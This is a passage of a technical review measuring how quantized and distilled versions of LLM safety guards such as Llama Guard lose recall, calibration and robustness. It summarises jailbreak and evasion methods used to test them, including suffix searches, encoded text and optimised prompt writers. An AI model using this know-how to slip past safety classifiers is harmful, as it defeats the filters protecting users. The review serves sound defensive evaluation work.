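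Finally, they distilled an 8-billion-parameter guard into the small one, which added 1.3 points of F1. (The paper's introduction names Llama Guard 2-8B as the teacher, and its section on distillation names Llama Guard 3-8B.)

The finished build scores slightly better than the original in English, but some other results are much worse:

| Measure | Llama Guard 3-1B | Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 |
|---|---|---|
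| English F1 | 0.899 | 0.904 |
| French F1 | 0.939 | 0.873 |
| German false positive rate | 0.06 | 0.135 |

According to the paper's text, F1 stayed the same or improved after compression in five of the eight non-English languages, but its table shows only four. The false positive rate rose in six of the eight. In German, it went from 6% to 13.5%. The English results alone would suggest that compression did no harm.

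These figures don't isolate the effect of quantization, because the two models differ by all four changes. Distillation alone added 1.3 points, more than the total English gain of 0.5. If those 1.3 points carry over to the English test, the other steps together lowered the score by about 0.8 points, and distillation masked the loss. The drop in French could come from the missing layers, the rounding, or too little French in the fine-tuning data. Separating these causes would require testing intermediate models, such as one that is pruned and distilled but keeps 16-bit weights.

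For someone deciding whether to ship this particular file, the combined comparison is still the relevant one, though the paper reports no attack test.

### Red Hat's builds of Llama Guard 4

Red Hat, a software company, provides a cleaner comparison. It published quantized builds of Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter guard. The builds have the same layers as the original and no extra training, and Red Hat tested all of them with the same software, so any difference in score should come from the rounding.

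Red Hat made the 4-bit build with GPTQ in groups of 128 weights, and used 1,024 text samples to tune the rounding. The samples came from a general-purpose dataset for compressing language models, and the published script does not select harmful prompts. For the 8-bit integer build, which rounds activations as well as weights, Red Hat used 512 samples from the same dataset. The 8-bit floating-point build needed no sample text. All three builds keep the output layer and the image-processing parts at their original precision.

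The test data comes from *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez), which collected 40 datasets because researchers had no standard way to compare guards. Red Hat's results cover 39 datasets, including some that were added to the benchmark later. For each dataset, Red Hat divides the quantized model's score by the original's to get a "recovery" percentage, then averages the percentages. The last two columns below count the datasets on which recall fell or rose.

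| Model | Average F1 | F1 recovery | Average recall | Recall recovery | Recall fell | Recall rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.671 | | 0.571 | | | |
| 4-bit weights | 0.665 | 99.1% | 0.563 | 98.5% | 28 | 8 |
| 8-bit integers | 0.669 | 99.4% | 0.568 | 99.3% | 22 | 10 |
| 8-bit floating point | 0.673 | 100.5% | 0.573 | 100.9% | 11 | 19 |

*Optimizing generative AI models quantization* (2025) says that all the quantized models in Red Hat's repository recover more than 99% of their baseline accuracy. The 4-bit guard meets that standard on F1 but falls slightly short on recall, which matters more for a filter meant to catch harmful text.

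The loss also looks systematic. If rounding moved recall up or down at random, a split as uneven as 28 to 8 would occur about once in 800 tries. That figure assumes independent datasets, and some of these share material, so the real odds are less extreme. Still, the 4-bit build seems slightly biased towards "safe". The floating-point build shows no such bias. Its recovery of more than 100% probably reflects small changes that can go either way, rather than an improvement from rounding.

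### What average recovery hides

Recovery percentages are hard to relate to harm, but they are easy to convert into missed items. For every 10,000 harmful items, the number of extra misses is

extra misses = 10,000 × (original's recall − build's recall)

The table applies this to the 4-bit build on a few of the datasets.

| Dataset | Original's recall | 4-bit recall | Recall recovery | Original's misses per 10,000 | Extra misses per 10,000 |
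|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecodingTrust Stereotypes | 0.419 | 0.370 | 88.3% | 5,810 | 490 |
| I-CoNa | 0.719 | 0.685 | 95.3% | 2,810 | 340 |
| HarmfulQA | 0.231 | 0.210 | 90.9% | 7,690 | 210 |
| HEx-PHI | 0.933 | 0.913 | 97.9% | 670 | 200 |
| BeaverTails 330k | 0.591 | 0.584 | 98.8% | 4,090 | 70 |
| TDCRedTeaming | 0.900 | 0.920 | 102.2% | 1,000 | −200 |
| Average of all 39 | 0.571 | 0.563 | 98.5% | 4,294 | 77 |

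Almost none of these datasets is close to the average of 77 extra misses per 10,000. On the stereotype prompts, the 4-bit build misses 490 more per 10,000, over six times the average. Only the 4-bit build lost recall on these prompts; the two 8-bit builds did slightly better than the original (recall of 0.424 and 0.430). This may be because the dataset fills a limited number of templates with different groups of people, so many prompts could have similar scores and cross the guard's threshold together. That is a guess, because Red Hat published only F1 and recall for each dataset, not the guard's score on each prompt.

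On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions, the quantized build keeps 97.9% of the original's recall, but it misses 870 instructions per 10,000 where the original missed 670, an increase of 30%. When a guard already catches most harmful text, a small relative loss in recall can mean a large relative increase in the amount that gets through.

Averaging percentages also gives small datasets too much weight. On I-Controversial, recall rose from 0.425 to 0.450, which would be consistent with detecting 17 and then 18 of 40 prompts. If so, that one prompt raised the average recall recovery by 0.15 points, while the loss on BeaverTails, part of a collection of about 330,000 examples, lowered it by 0.03. A small dataset can also make a build look worse than it is. The 8-bit integer build's recall on I-Physical-Safety fell from 0.340 to 0.310, which would be a difference of three detections on 100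 harmful prompts. Red Hat's tables include neither dataset sizes nor confidence intervals, so a reader has to look these up before relying on any single row.

F1 can hide a fall in recall even within one dataset. On Toxic Chat, the 4-bit build has the same F1 as the original, 0.433, for a recovery of 100%. But its recall fell from 0.519 to 0.508, which is 110 extra misses per 10,000 harmful examples. The build also raised fewer false alarms, so its implied precision rose from about 37% to 38%, which offset the fall in recall. Some developers would accept that exchange, but they couldn't detect it from F1 alone.

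False alarms are harder to assess because Red Hat's tables contain only F1 and recall, although the *GuardBench* software can also report false positive rates. On more than half of the 39 datasets, the original model's F1 equals 2 × recall / (1 + recall), to within rounding. F1 takes that value when precision is perfect, so these datasets probably contain no harmless examples. Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) points out that a guard that blocks every prompt would get a perfect score on such data.

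A guard's benchmark score can also stay the same after quantization while its individual verdicts change. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) summarizes two studies of general language models. In one, 5% to 13.6% of answers flipped between correct and incorrect after quantization, although overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. In the other, which covered 50 quantized models, up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased, while average bias scores hardly changed. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to flip as confident ones.

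Guards may behave similarly, though neither study tested one. Churn is the share of prompts whose label differs between two versions of a model. On JBB Behaviors, the original and the 4-bit build both flag 86% of the harmful prompts. These could be the same prompts, or the 4-bit build could miss ten that the original flagged and flag ten that the original missed. An average user wouldn't notice, but an attacker who finds a newly missed prompt can use it repeatedly, even if the build now catches others. Calculating churn requires both models' verdicts on each prompt, but the published tables give only totals.

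Llama Guard 4 misses about 43% of harmful items on average before quantization, perhaps partly because some of the datasets define harm more broadly than Meta does. Compared with that baseline, the increase from 4,294 misses to 4,371 is small overall. 4-bit rounding is a more serious problem for a developer whose main concern is hateful or stereotyped content, and either 8-bit build looks safer for that use.

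### Smaller tests of 8-bit guards

Quantizing to 8 bits lowered the score more in a much smaller guard. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues distilled Llama Guard 3-8B into a student with 0.5 billion parameters, then converted the student to 8 bits for use on an ordinary processor. On 1,176 harmful prompts, the student's macro-F1 (the unweighted average of its F1 scores in seven harm categories) fell 3.6 points, from 0.503 to 0.467. Red Hat's 8-bit integer build lost only 0.2 points of F1.

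The two results aren't directly comparable, because macro-F1 also falls when a guard still flags a prompt but assigns it the wrong category. The conversion also changed the software that runs the model, which could account for part of the drop. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues think the loss is consistent with borderline verdicts shifting at a fixed threshold. The 8-bit score lies just outside the full-precision student's 95% confidence interval of 0.472 to 0.535. Small models may be more sensitive to quantization, but one student isn't enough to establish that.

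The paper reports the lower score alongside the speed of the 8-bit build, about 128 milliseconds per request. Its false positive rate of 3.8% comes from the full-precision student, so the speed and the false positive rate don't describe the same model.

Quantization had also affected this student's training labels. To fit the teacher on a GPU with 8 GB of memory, the researchers ran it at 4 bits while it labelled about 97,000 training prompts. Except for a few corrections, the 4-bit teacher's mistakes became training targets for the student. Comparing the quantized student with its full-precision version can't reveal these errors, because both versions learned from the same labels.

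One published comparison does use attack prompts. *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (Shahin and Alsmadi, 2026) tested ten Llama models on 100 prompts based on a list of security risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The prompts use techniques such as role-play and encoded text. Llama Guard 3-8B detected 33 of them, and its 8-bit version detected 28. The paper concludes that quantization "appears to be a poor strategy for security deployments".

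A difference of five prompts is too small to support that conclusion. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the difference is 5 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Both models received the same prompts, so a more sensitive paired test is possible, but the paper doesn't report which prompts each model caught. The strongest evidence of a real loss would be if the 8-bit version lost exactly five prompts and gained none. Even then, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time if each change were equally likely to go either way. If it lost ten and gained five, that probability would be 30%.

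The ranking of the other models suggests that the test wasn't measuring the guards' normal performance:

| Model | Prompts detected, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 76 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, a general model | 73 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 33 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B, 8-bit | 28 |
| Llama Guard 2-8B | 7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, a general model | 0 |

A general model with a billion parameters and no training as a guard did more than twice as well as an 8-billion-parameter guard, most likely because of the question Shahin and Alsmadi asked. They put "is this prompt safe or not?" to every model, whereas Llama Guard expects its own template with a list of forbidden categories. They then searched each answer for the word "unsafe". All 100 prompts were attacks, so a model that usually answered "unsafe" would do well even if it couldn't tell attacks from safe prompts.

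Many of the prompts also involve risks that Llama Guard 3 was not trained to flag. Its Hugging Face model card lists 14 hazard categories, such as violent crimes, defamation and child sexual exploitation. The OWASP list includes software supply chains and excessive use of computing resources, which are not among those categories.

The baseline also has a problem. Shahin and Alsmadi say they loaded the original at 16 bits, which takes about 16 gigabytes for a model of this size, yet they report 4.89 gigabytes. Either they measured memory in an unusual way or the "full-precision" model was already compressed. The 8-bit version was also slower, at 0.42 seconds per prompt against 0.17, since fewer bits save time only when the software handles them efficiently. The test provides very little evidence about whether 8-bit rounding weakens a guard.

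### Other quantized guards

Few before-and-after figures are available for other guards, and most are single numbers. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter guard that keeps over 98% of its benchmark accuracy after quantization with GPTQ, which cuts latency by a factor of 3.7 and memory use by a factor of 4.2. It gives the new size as 3.3 billion parameters, but quantization doesn't remove parameters. The figure seems to be 14 divided by 4.2, to reflect the smaller memory use. Keeping just over 98% of the accuracy could still mean a noticeable loss. If the original were right 90% of the time, keeping 98% of that would mean 180 more mistakes per 10,000 items.

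The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares models of different sizes, such as 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, which doesn't show how quantizing one of them would change its scores. Its scoring method could also hide such a change. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. The report's averages use whichever mode scores better on each benchmark. If quantization made a model slightly more lenient, its score could fall in one mode, but the average would then use the other mode's score and might barely change. A fair comparison would fix the mode in advance.

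IBM's Granite Guardian models come closer to an independent test, but the test is of pruning, not quantization. According to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, removing redundant layers shrank one of them from 8 to 5 billion parameters and made it 1.4 times as fast "without any loss in accuracy". The smaller model ranked third on GuardBench's public leaderboard, where the top four all scored 85% or 86%. These average scores support IBM's claim, but averaging over 40 datasets could hide losses like those of the 4-bit Llama Guard 4.

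IBM Research mentions quantized versions as well, but gives no scores for them. Volunteers who quantize guards tend to test them lightly. In *Shieldstral 1.0 3B INT8*, the developer sahilchachra describes checking an 8-bit build on a small set of handmade examples rather than running the original's full evaluation. Such a check can catch a broken conversion, but not a drop of a few points in recall. The download page for IBM's *granite-guardian-3.3-8b-GGUF* offers several quantized versions of one guard and refers readers to the original's model card for details. Any benchmark scores there are for the full-precision model, and versions at different bit widths may not all come equally close to them.

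## Attack tests on distilled and small guards

Developers of distilled guards have published more attack results than developers of quantized ones. But no published experiment appears to tailor one attack to a guard and another to its compressed copy, which would show how much robustness is lost in compression. The closest experiment uses sentiment classifiers instead of guards. Tests on guards mostly use fixed lists of known attacks.

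### HarmAug's student and its teacher

Lee and colleagues distilled Llama Guard 3-8B into DeBERTa-v3-large, a 435-million-parameter network that outputs a score instead of generating text. They included each of their 100,000 synthetic instructions in the training data three times: with a refusal, with a harmful reply and with no reply. The teacher labelled all three versions. The student also trained on WildGuardMix, a public dataset with its own labels, so it didn't learn only from its teacher.

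| Test set | Teacher | Student without synthetic data | Student with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation (F1) | 0.806 | 0.709 | 0.724 |
| ToxicChat (F1) | 0.486 | 0.612 | 0.628 |
| HarmBench (F1) | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.833 |
| WildGuardMix (F1) | 0.685 | 0.751 | 0.758 |
| Average F1 | 0.708 | 0.727 | 0.736 |
| Average AUPRC | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.836 |

The student beat a teacher almost twenty times its size on both average F1 and average AUPRC. But about two thirds of the F1 gain was there without the synthetic data, which helped more with AUPRC. Some of the F1 gain probably comes from WildGuardMix, since the student scores 7 points higher than its teacher on that dataset's own test split. The student scores 8 points lower on OpenAI Moderation, so a student can outscore its teacher on average while losing some of what the teacher could detect.

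Smaller students did worse:

| Student | Parameters | Average F1 | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large | 435 million | 0.736 | 0.836 |
| DeBERTa-base | 184 million | 0.709 | 0.809 |
| DeBERTa-small | 142 million | 0.678 | 0.795 |
| DeBERTa-xsmall | 71 million | 0.644 | 0.759 |
| Qwen2-Instruct | 494 million | 0.691 | 0.706 |

The decline varies by benchmark. Between the largest and smallest DeBERTa, F1 fell by 4 points on HarmBench and by 20 on ToxicChat, which consists of real conversations with a chatbot. Architecture matters too, because the Qwen2 student has the most parameters but the lowest AUPRC. Lee and colleagues ran their attack tests only on the 435-million-parameter DeBERTa, so the tests don't show whether resistance to attack declines with size in the same way.

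### Known attacks and encoded text

Lee and colleagues gave the teacher and student models prompts from several published jailbreak methods. The methods included a gradient-guided search for text to append to a request, a genetic algorithm, and a second language model that keeps rewriting the request. Both models detected these attacks well.

The method called "Adaptive Attacks" adapts its prompts to a chat model. Lee and colleagues describe no attack adapted to the student, so all of these prompts are a static attack set for the student. The results show only that the student still recognizes known jailbreak styles.

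Both models failed on requests encoded as numeric character codes, with AUPRC below 0.5. Lee and colleagues trained each model for 200 more steps on a mixture of encoded text and WildGuardMix. The student's AUPRC rose above 0.9 on encoded text and stayed above 0.8 on WildGuardMix, while the teacher still performed poorly. The student also took about half as long to train, which is an advantage for a guard that needs frequent updates.

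The recovery is less impressive than it sounds. The encoded dataset has only 25 pairs of instructions and replies, and Lee and colleagues don't describe setting any aside for testing, so the student may have been tested on the examples it had just trained on. All 25 pairs are harmful, and AUPRC can fall below 1 only if the test also includes harmless items, which the paper doesn't describe. If those items were ordinary text, the student could have scored well by flagging anything encoded. That might be acceptable for some products, but it wouldn't carry over to a different encoding.

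### Optimizing prompts against the student

HarmAug's most informative test came from an attempt to save computing time. Developers sometimes train a language model to write harmful prompts, so that they can find a chat model's weaknesses before release. A guard scores each attempt, and the score serves as the reward. Lee and colleagues used their student as the scorer, with this reward R for a prompt x:

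log R(x) = (1/β) · average of log q(harmful | x, y) + (1/γ) · log p(x)

Here y is one of five replies from the chat model, q is the guard's probability that the exchange is harmful, and p(x) is the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to the prompt. Including p(x) keeps the prompt natural. The constants β and γ set the balance between the two terms.

After training, the prompt writer produced 1,024 prompts, and the teacher scored them together with new replies. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with two older classifiers, RoBERTa-R4 and HateBERT, as the scorer.

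| Guard that supplied the reward | Its own average score | Teacher's average score |
|---|---|---|
| HarmAug student | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| RoBERTa-R4 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| HateBERT | 0.84 | 0.00 |

This is a test of agreement under pressure. Ordinary benchmarks sample prompts without regard to the guard, whereas this search moves towards whatever the guard scores highly, including its mistakes. With the older classifiers, it found text that they rated harmful and the teacher rated harmless. With the student, it found text that both models rated harmful. (The older classifiers learned to detect hate speech from other data, so they may also define harm differently from Llama Guard.)

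But the search rewards prompts that the student scores as harmful, so it can expose false alarms but tends to avoid misses. If the student gives a prompt 0.95 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the search will tend to find more prompts like it, and the teacher's low scores will reveal the false alarms. If the student gives a prompt 0.05 and the teacher gives it 0.95, the search moves away from it, even though a harmful request that the student misses is what an attacker wants. The result of 0.82 is therefore good evidence that optimization doesn't easily produce false alarms in this student, at least by the teacher's standard, but weak evidence about misses.

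A developer could reverse the test by rewarding low scores from the student and requiring the teacher or a human to confirm that the request is still harmful. Running the same search against the teacher, with humans judging harm in both searches, would provide the missing comparison between the two models.

### ADRAG

Apple's ADRAG adds adversarial training to distillation. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes distilling a 395-million-parameter teacher into a 149-million-parameter student. For each query, the guard retrieves similar labelled examples from a database and uses them as extra input. These examples can help the guard classify ambiguous queries, such as a song title that sounds like a threat, but a misleading example can push it towards the wrong label.

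The adversarial training mostly targets this retrieval step. A language model rewrote the retrieved examples, and reinforcement learning rewarded it when its rewrites led the teacher to a wrong answer. Guo, Bian and colleagues also varied the retrieval method, included less relevant examples, and made typo-like changes to queries and examples. These perturbations cover noisy text and bad retrieved material, but not attacks that rephrase a whole request to disguise its purpose.

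The published distillation loss compares teacher and student only on the ordinary retrieved examples. Unlike Adversarially Robust Distillation, it does not train the student on attacks generated against the student itself.

In one set of ablations (tests that add or remove parts of a method), Guo, Bian and colleagues trained only on WildJailbreak, a dataset of jailbreak prompts, and tested on six datasets.

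| Training | Parameters | F1 on WildJailbreak | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 395 million | 0.946 | 0.557 |
| With retrieved examples | 395 million | 0.950 | 0.563 |
| With retrieval and adversarial training | 395 million | 0.950 | 0.600 |
| Distilled student | 149 million | 0.939 | 0.592 |

Adversarial training raised the average by 3.7 points but made no difference on WildJailbreak, where the model was already close to the maximum. Some of the average gain may come from a change in retrieval. The version without adversarial training used only very similar examples, so it had retrieved material for just 0.5% of WildJailbreak queries. The adversarially trained version accepted looser matches and had retrieved material for 99%.

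A second ablation tested whether the small model needs a teacher. Adversarial training applied directly to a 149-million-parameter model gave an average F1 of 0.792 across ten benchmarks, after 600 trials with different settings. Distillation gave 0.821 after 100 trials, close to the teacher's 0.831. The advantage of distillation is clear, though all three numbers may be a little high because they appear to come from the trials that scored best on these same benchmarks.

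In the main comparison, the student scored below its teacher on all ten benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. On WildJailbreak, F1 fell from 0.932 to 0.916. All ten benchmarks are fixed datasets, and nobody disturbed the retrieval step at test time or searched for prompts that fool the student. The experiments therefore don't show whether the student kept whatever robustness its teacher had gained.

### Attacks fitted to a teacher and its students

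Guo, Yang and colleagues (2021) ran separate attacks on a teacher and its students in *RoSearch*, though none of these models was a guard. The teacher was BERT, an early text encoder, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. AdaBERT and PKD are students distilled from it by two existing methods. The attack replaces words with near-synonyms until the label changes.

| | BERT (teacher) | AdaBERT | PKD |
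|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary reviews | 92.3% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| Accuracy under an attack fitted to the model | 12.4% | 7.1% | 6.2% |
| Average share of words changed | 19.3% | 14.0% | 14.7% |
| Average queries needed per attack | 169 | 113 | 121 |
| Accuracy on successful attacks against BERT | 0% | 53.7% | 56.4% |

The students were less robust than their teacher, but the teacher was not robust either. The drop in accuracy under attack from 12.4% to 7.1% matters less than the fact that both models fail on most attacked reviews. When accuracy is this low, the effort an attack requires is more informative. An attacker needed about a third fewer queries to fool AdaBERT than to fool BERT, and changed fewer words.

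Attacks fitted to each student reduce its accuracy to 6% or 7%. The last row shows that the students correctly classify more than half of the attacks that had worked on BERT, so a static test, which reuses those attacks, could mislead a tester into concluding that distillation had made the students more robust.

Guo, Yang and colleagues also distilled AdaBERT from an adversarially trained BERT that kept 21.3% accuracy under attack. This raised AdaBERT's own accuracy under attack only from 7.1% to 7.3%. Adversarially training AdaBERT itself raised it to 22.0%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 89.0% to 73.4%. That loss would probably be unacceptable in a guard.

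As a remedy, they searched over student architectures and kept the ones that did well under attack. On several datasets, this raised accuracy under attack from 7–18% to 45.8–47.8%, with a small loss of ordinary accuracy. If guards behave similarly, a developer might gain more from choosing the student's architecture carefully than from finding a more robust teacher.

Quantization had the opposite effect on similar classifiers. In *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers* (2024), quantized versions of BERT and of a distilled BERT kept more accuracy than the originals under three word-substitution attacks. The quantized models may really be more robust, or rounding may have hindered the attacks' search, as it did with some image networks. *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models* (2024) also found that five compressed versions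 of BERT differed significantly from the original in vulnerability to attack. These results are a reason not to assume in advance that compression will raise or lower robustness.

For language models that generate text, the nearest experiment is the one on the quantized Qwen3-4B chat model from the first section. Agnihotri and colleagues found text that increased harmful compliance only in the quantized copy, but didn't search for text that works only on the original. Their result shows that the two models have different weaknesses, but not which is easier to attack. Often, the quantized model's replies also seemed to comply but contained little harmful information.

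### Does a smaller classifier have to be weaker?

Distillation usually makes a model smaller, so the student might lose robustness because of its size alone. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of size on classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, none of which they distilled. They tailored each attack to the model and input, mainly by searching for a short string to append to the text. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the original text correctly, so a small model's ordinary mistakes didn't make it look less robust.

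Without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On comparing the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed somewhat more robust at judging whether a reply is harmless, a task fairly similar to a guard's job, although even the largest classified only about 71% of ordinary examples correctly.

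*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested 14 guards on 79,331 samples and found no correlation between size and detection. A 4-billion-parameter guard had the highest recall, at 84%, while some guards with 12 and 20 billion parameters missed up to 75% of unsafe content. The test data were fixed and the guards came from different developers, so the comparison mainly shows that training and thresholds can matter more than size.

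Model size had a more consistent effect once Howe and colleagues added adversarial training. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness.

Larger models were also more robust when the attack changed. After training on strings at the end of the text, they kept most of their robustness against strings placed 90% of the way through, whereas smaller models improved slowly or stopped improving. No model's robustness transferred reliably to strings at the start. A small student might therefore resist the attacks in its training data about as well as a large guard does but fail more often on variations. Tests that use only the training attacks would miss that difference.

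### Public prompts and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The new prompts often present a harmful request as ordinary business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

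These two percentages aren't directly comparable because more than a third of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A guard that rarely flags anything will therefore score much better on the public set. Young's overall totals allow an estimate of recall on each set. The ranges below reflect uncertainty about how each guard classified the 10 harmless new prompts.

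| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |

Qwen3Guard's recall does fall, by more than 50 points. Llama Guard 3-8B, HarmAug's teacher, seems to lose 26 points of accuracy, but its recall hardly changes. It misses almost four in five harmful prompts in both sets.

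Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have seen some of the public prompts in training, but can't confirm it. The new prompts could also be harder, or their labels more debatable. One published example asks what protects against social engineering (manipulating people into revealing information), which many people would consider a reasonable question. Whatever the cause, a high score on public attack prompts is poor evidence of how a guard will perform on unfamiliar ones. If a developer trains a student on public prompts and then tests it on similar ones, the student's answers can closely match the teacher's on the test even if both models fail on other prompts.

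Young also concludes that smaller guards may generalize better, partly because the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 was more accurate than the 8-billion version. But the smaller model wrongly flagged 36% of harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the larger one, so its higher accuracy may reflect a tendency to answer "unsafe". ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy also ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the prompt template. A test of a compressed guard should therefore use the same template for the original and compressed versions, and report false alarms alongside recall.

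Two of the ten guards sometimes answered harmful requests instead of classifying them. This happened in 13.6% of responses from Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% from Granite Guardian 3.2-5B. Distillation can remove this failure. HarmAug's student outputs only a score, so it can't write an answer.

None of the 1,445 prompts was adapted to a particular guard, so determined attackers would probably do better than these figures suggest.

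### Inherited weakness, lost robustness and training data

A distilled guard can miss an attack for at least three reasons. The teacher may have the same weakness, the student may have lost robustness that the teacher had, or the two models may have trained on different data. The remedies differ, but existing tests rarely separate the causes.

HarmAug's failure on encoded text looks inherited from its teacher, which also failed and labelled much of the student's training data. But a student of the same size trained without that teacher might also have failed if its data contained no encoded text. The student's later improvement suggests that missing examples were at least part of the problem. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) distils a guard's behaviour into a chat model and predicts that the resulting system will inherit weaknesses from both models.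 It also predicts that a strong attacker with access to the system's parameters could defeat it.

Showing that a model has lost robustness is harder, because it requires attacks of equal strength fitted to each model. The sentiment experiment provides such evidence, but its students differ from BERT in size and architecture as well as in training. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) helps to separate these causes by comparing distilled models with models of similar size trained without distillation. If both are equally weak, the smaller size is a more likely cause than the distillation.

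For a guard, the same design would need the teacher, the student, and a third model with the student's architecture, trained on the same data as the student but without a teacher. Training a second student on different prompts would show how much the data matters. A more robust teacher doesn't reliably produce a more robust student, since Lee and Chung found that it can produce a less robust one in image classification.

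The HarmAug student leads on WildGuardMix, but it had trained on that dataset, so the effect of the training data needs to be tested separately. ADRAG's small model trained without a teacher is a useful control for ordinary accuracy, but neither study reports such a control under an adaptive attack.

### Gamma-Guard, a cheap repair

Developers can also try to make a trained guard more robust. *Gamma-Guard* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds small trainable modules to Llama Guard 3-8B and leaves its original weights unchanged. The modules correct the guard's internal representation of text that an attacker has altered. They add less than 0.1% to the number of parameters and about 2% to the running time.

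The table shows average accuracy under 12 attacks that append text, substitute words or rewrite sentences.

| Test set | Original, attacked | Repaired, attacked | Original, ordinary text | Repaired, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2.8% | 94.2% | 100% | 92% |
| XSTest | 2.0% | 92.3% | 100% | 92% |
| AdvBench | 22.2% | 86.8% | 100% | 92% |

The gain is very large, but Lv and colleagues trained the modules on 600 examples from the same three datasets, half of them altered by similar attacks. They don't say whether they ran the attacks again on the repaired guard. If they reused text that had evaded the original guard, they tested the repaired guard only on a static attack set.

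The repair also lowers ordinary accuracy from 100% to 92%. The original guard's score was perfect partly because Lv and colleagues kept a label only when Llama Guard 3-8B, OpenAI's moderation service and a human agreed, so the repaired guard's errors were on easy cases. The results don't separate missed harm from false alarms. If the same error rate applied to harmless messages, a service would wrongly block 80,000 of every million.

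Lv and colleagues tested the repair only on uncompressed 8-billion-parameter guards. Quantization changes the internal representations that the modules correct, and a distilled student may have entirely different ones, so a developer would need to retrain the modules for a compressed guard and repeat the attack tests. Another option is to leave the small guard as it is and send difficult prompts to a larger one, as the SafeRoute system does.

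## Measurements of guard confidence and decision thresholds

A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Attack tests usually record only the verdict, but compression also changes the confidence score used to reach it.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), a tester sorts the guard's verdicts into bins by confidence. In each bin, the tester compares the average confidence with the share of correct verdicts:

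ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts that fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 verdicts with an average confidence of 95%, and 80% of them are correct. The second has 40 verdicts with an average confidence of 65%, and 60% of them are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11%.

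The Brier score is the average squared difference between the guard's probability of harm and the label, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If a guard scores two harmful prompts 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.2 and 0.1, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.36, 0.04 and 0.01, and the Brier score is 0.105. Lower is better for both metrics. A guard that scores every prompt 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25.

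A guard can have a low ECE without being useful. Suppose 30% of a test set is harmful and a guard gives every prompt a 0.3 probability of being harmful. The guard is 70% confident in "safe" and right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero, but at a threshold of 0.5 it catches no harmful prompts. Its Brier score is 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5.

### How a small shift changes recall

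Rounding acts on the guard's raw scores, so its effect is easiest to follow in the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. A threshold of 0.5 flags a harmful prompt with p = 0.55, which has a logit of 0.20. If rounding lowers the logit by 0.3, to −0.10, p falls to about 0.475 and the prompt passes.

If every logit falls by 0.3, the prompts stay in the same order and AUPRC doesn't change. But at a threshold of 0.5, the guard now misses every harmful prompt that the original scored between 0.5 and 0.574. If 4% of harmful prompts fall in that range, recall drops by 4 points. Lowering the threshold to 0.426 would restore the original decisions, because the shift is the same for every prompt.

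Even an uncompressed guard can rank harmful replies well but miss most of them at a fixed threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* reports that ShieldGemma 2B has an AUPRC of 0.909 on SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot replies, but an F1 of only 0.262 at a threshold of 0.5. If nearly everything it flags is harmful, that F1 corresponds to a recall of about 15%, so the guard scores most harmful replies below 0.5.

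### The 2024 study of guard calibration

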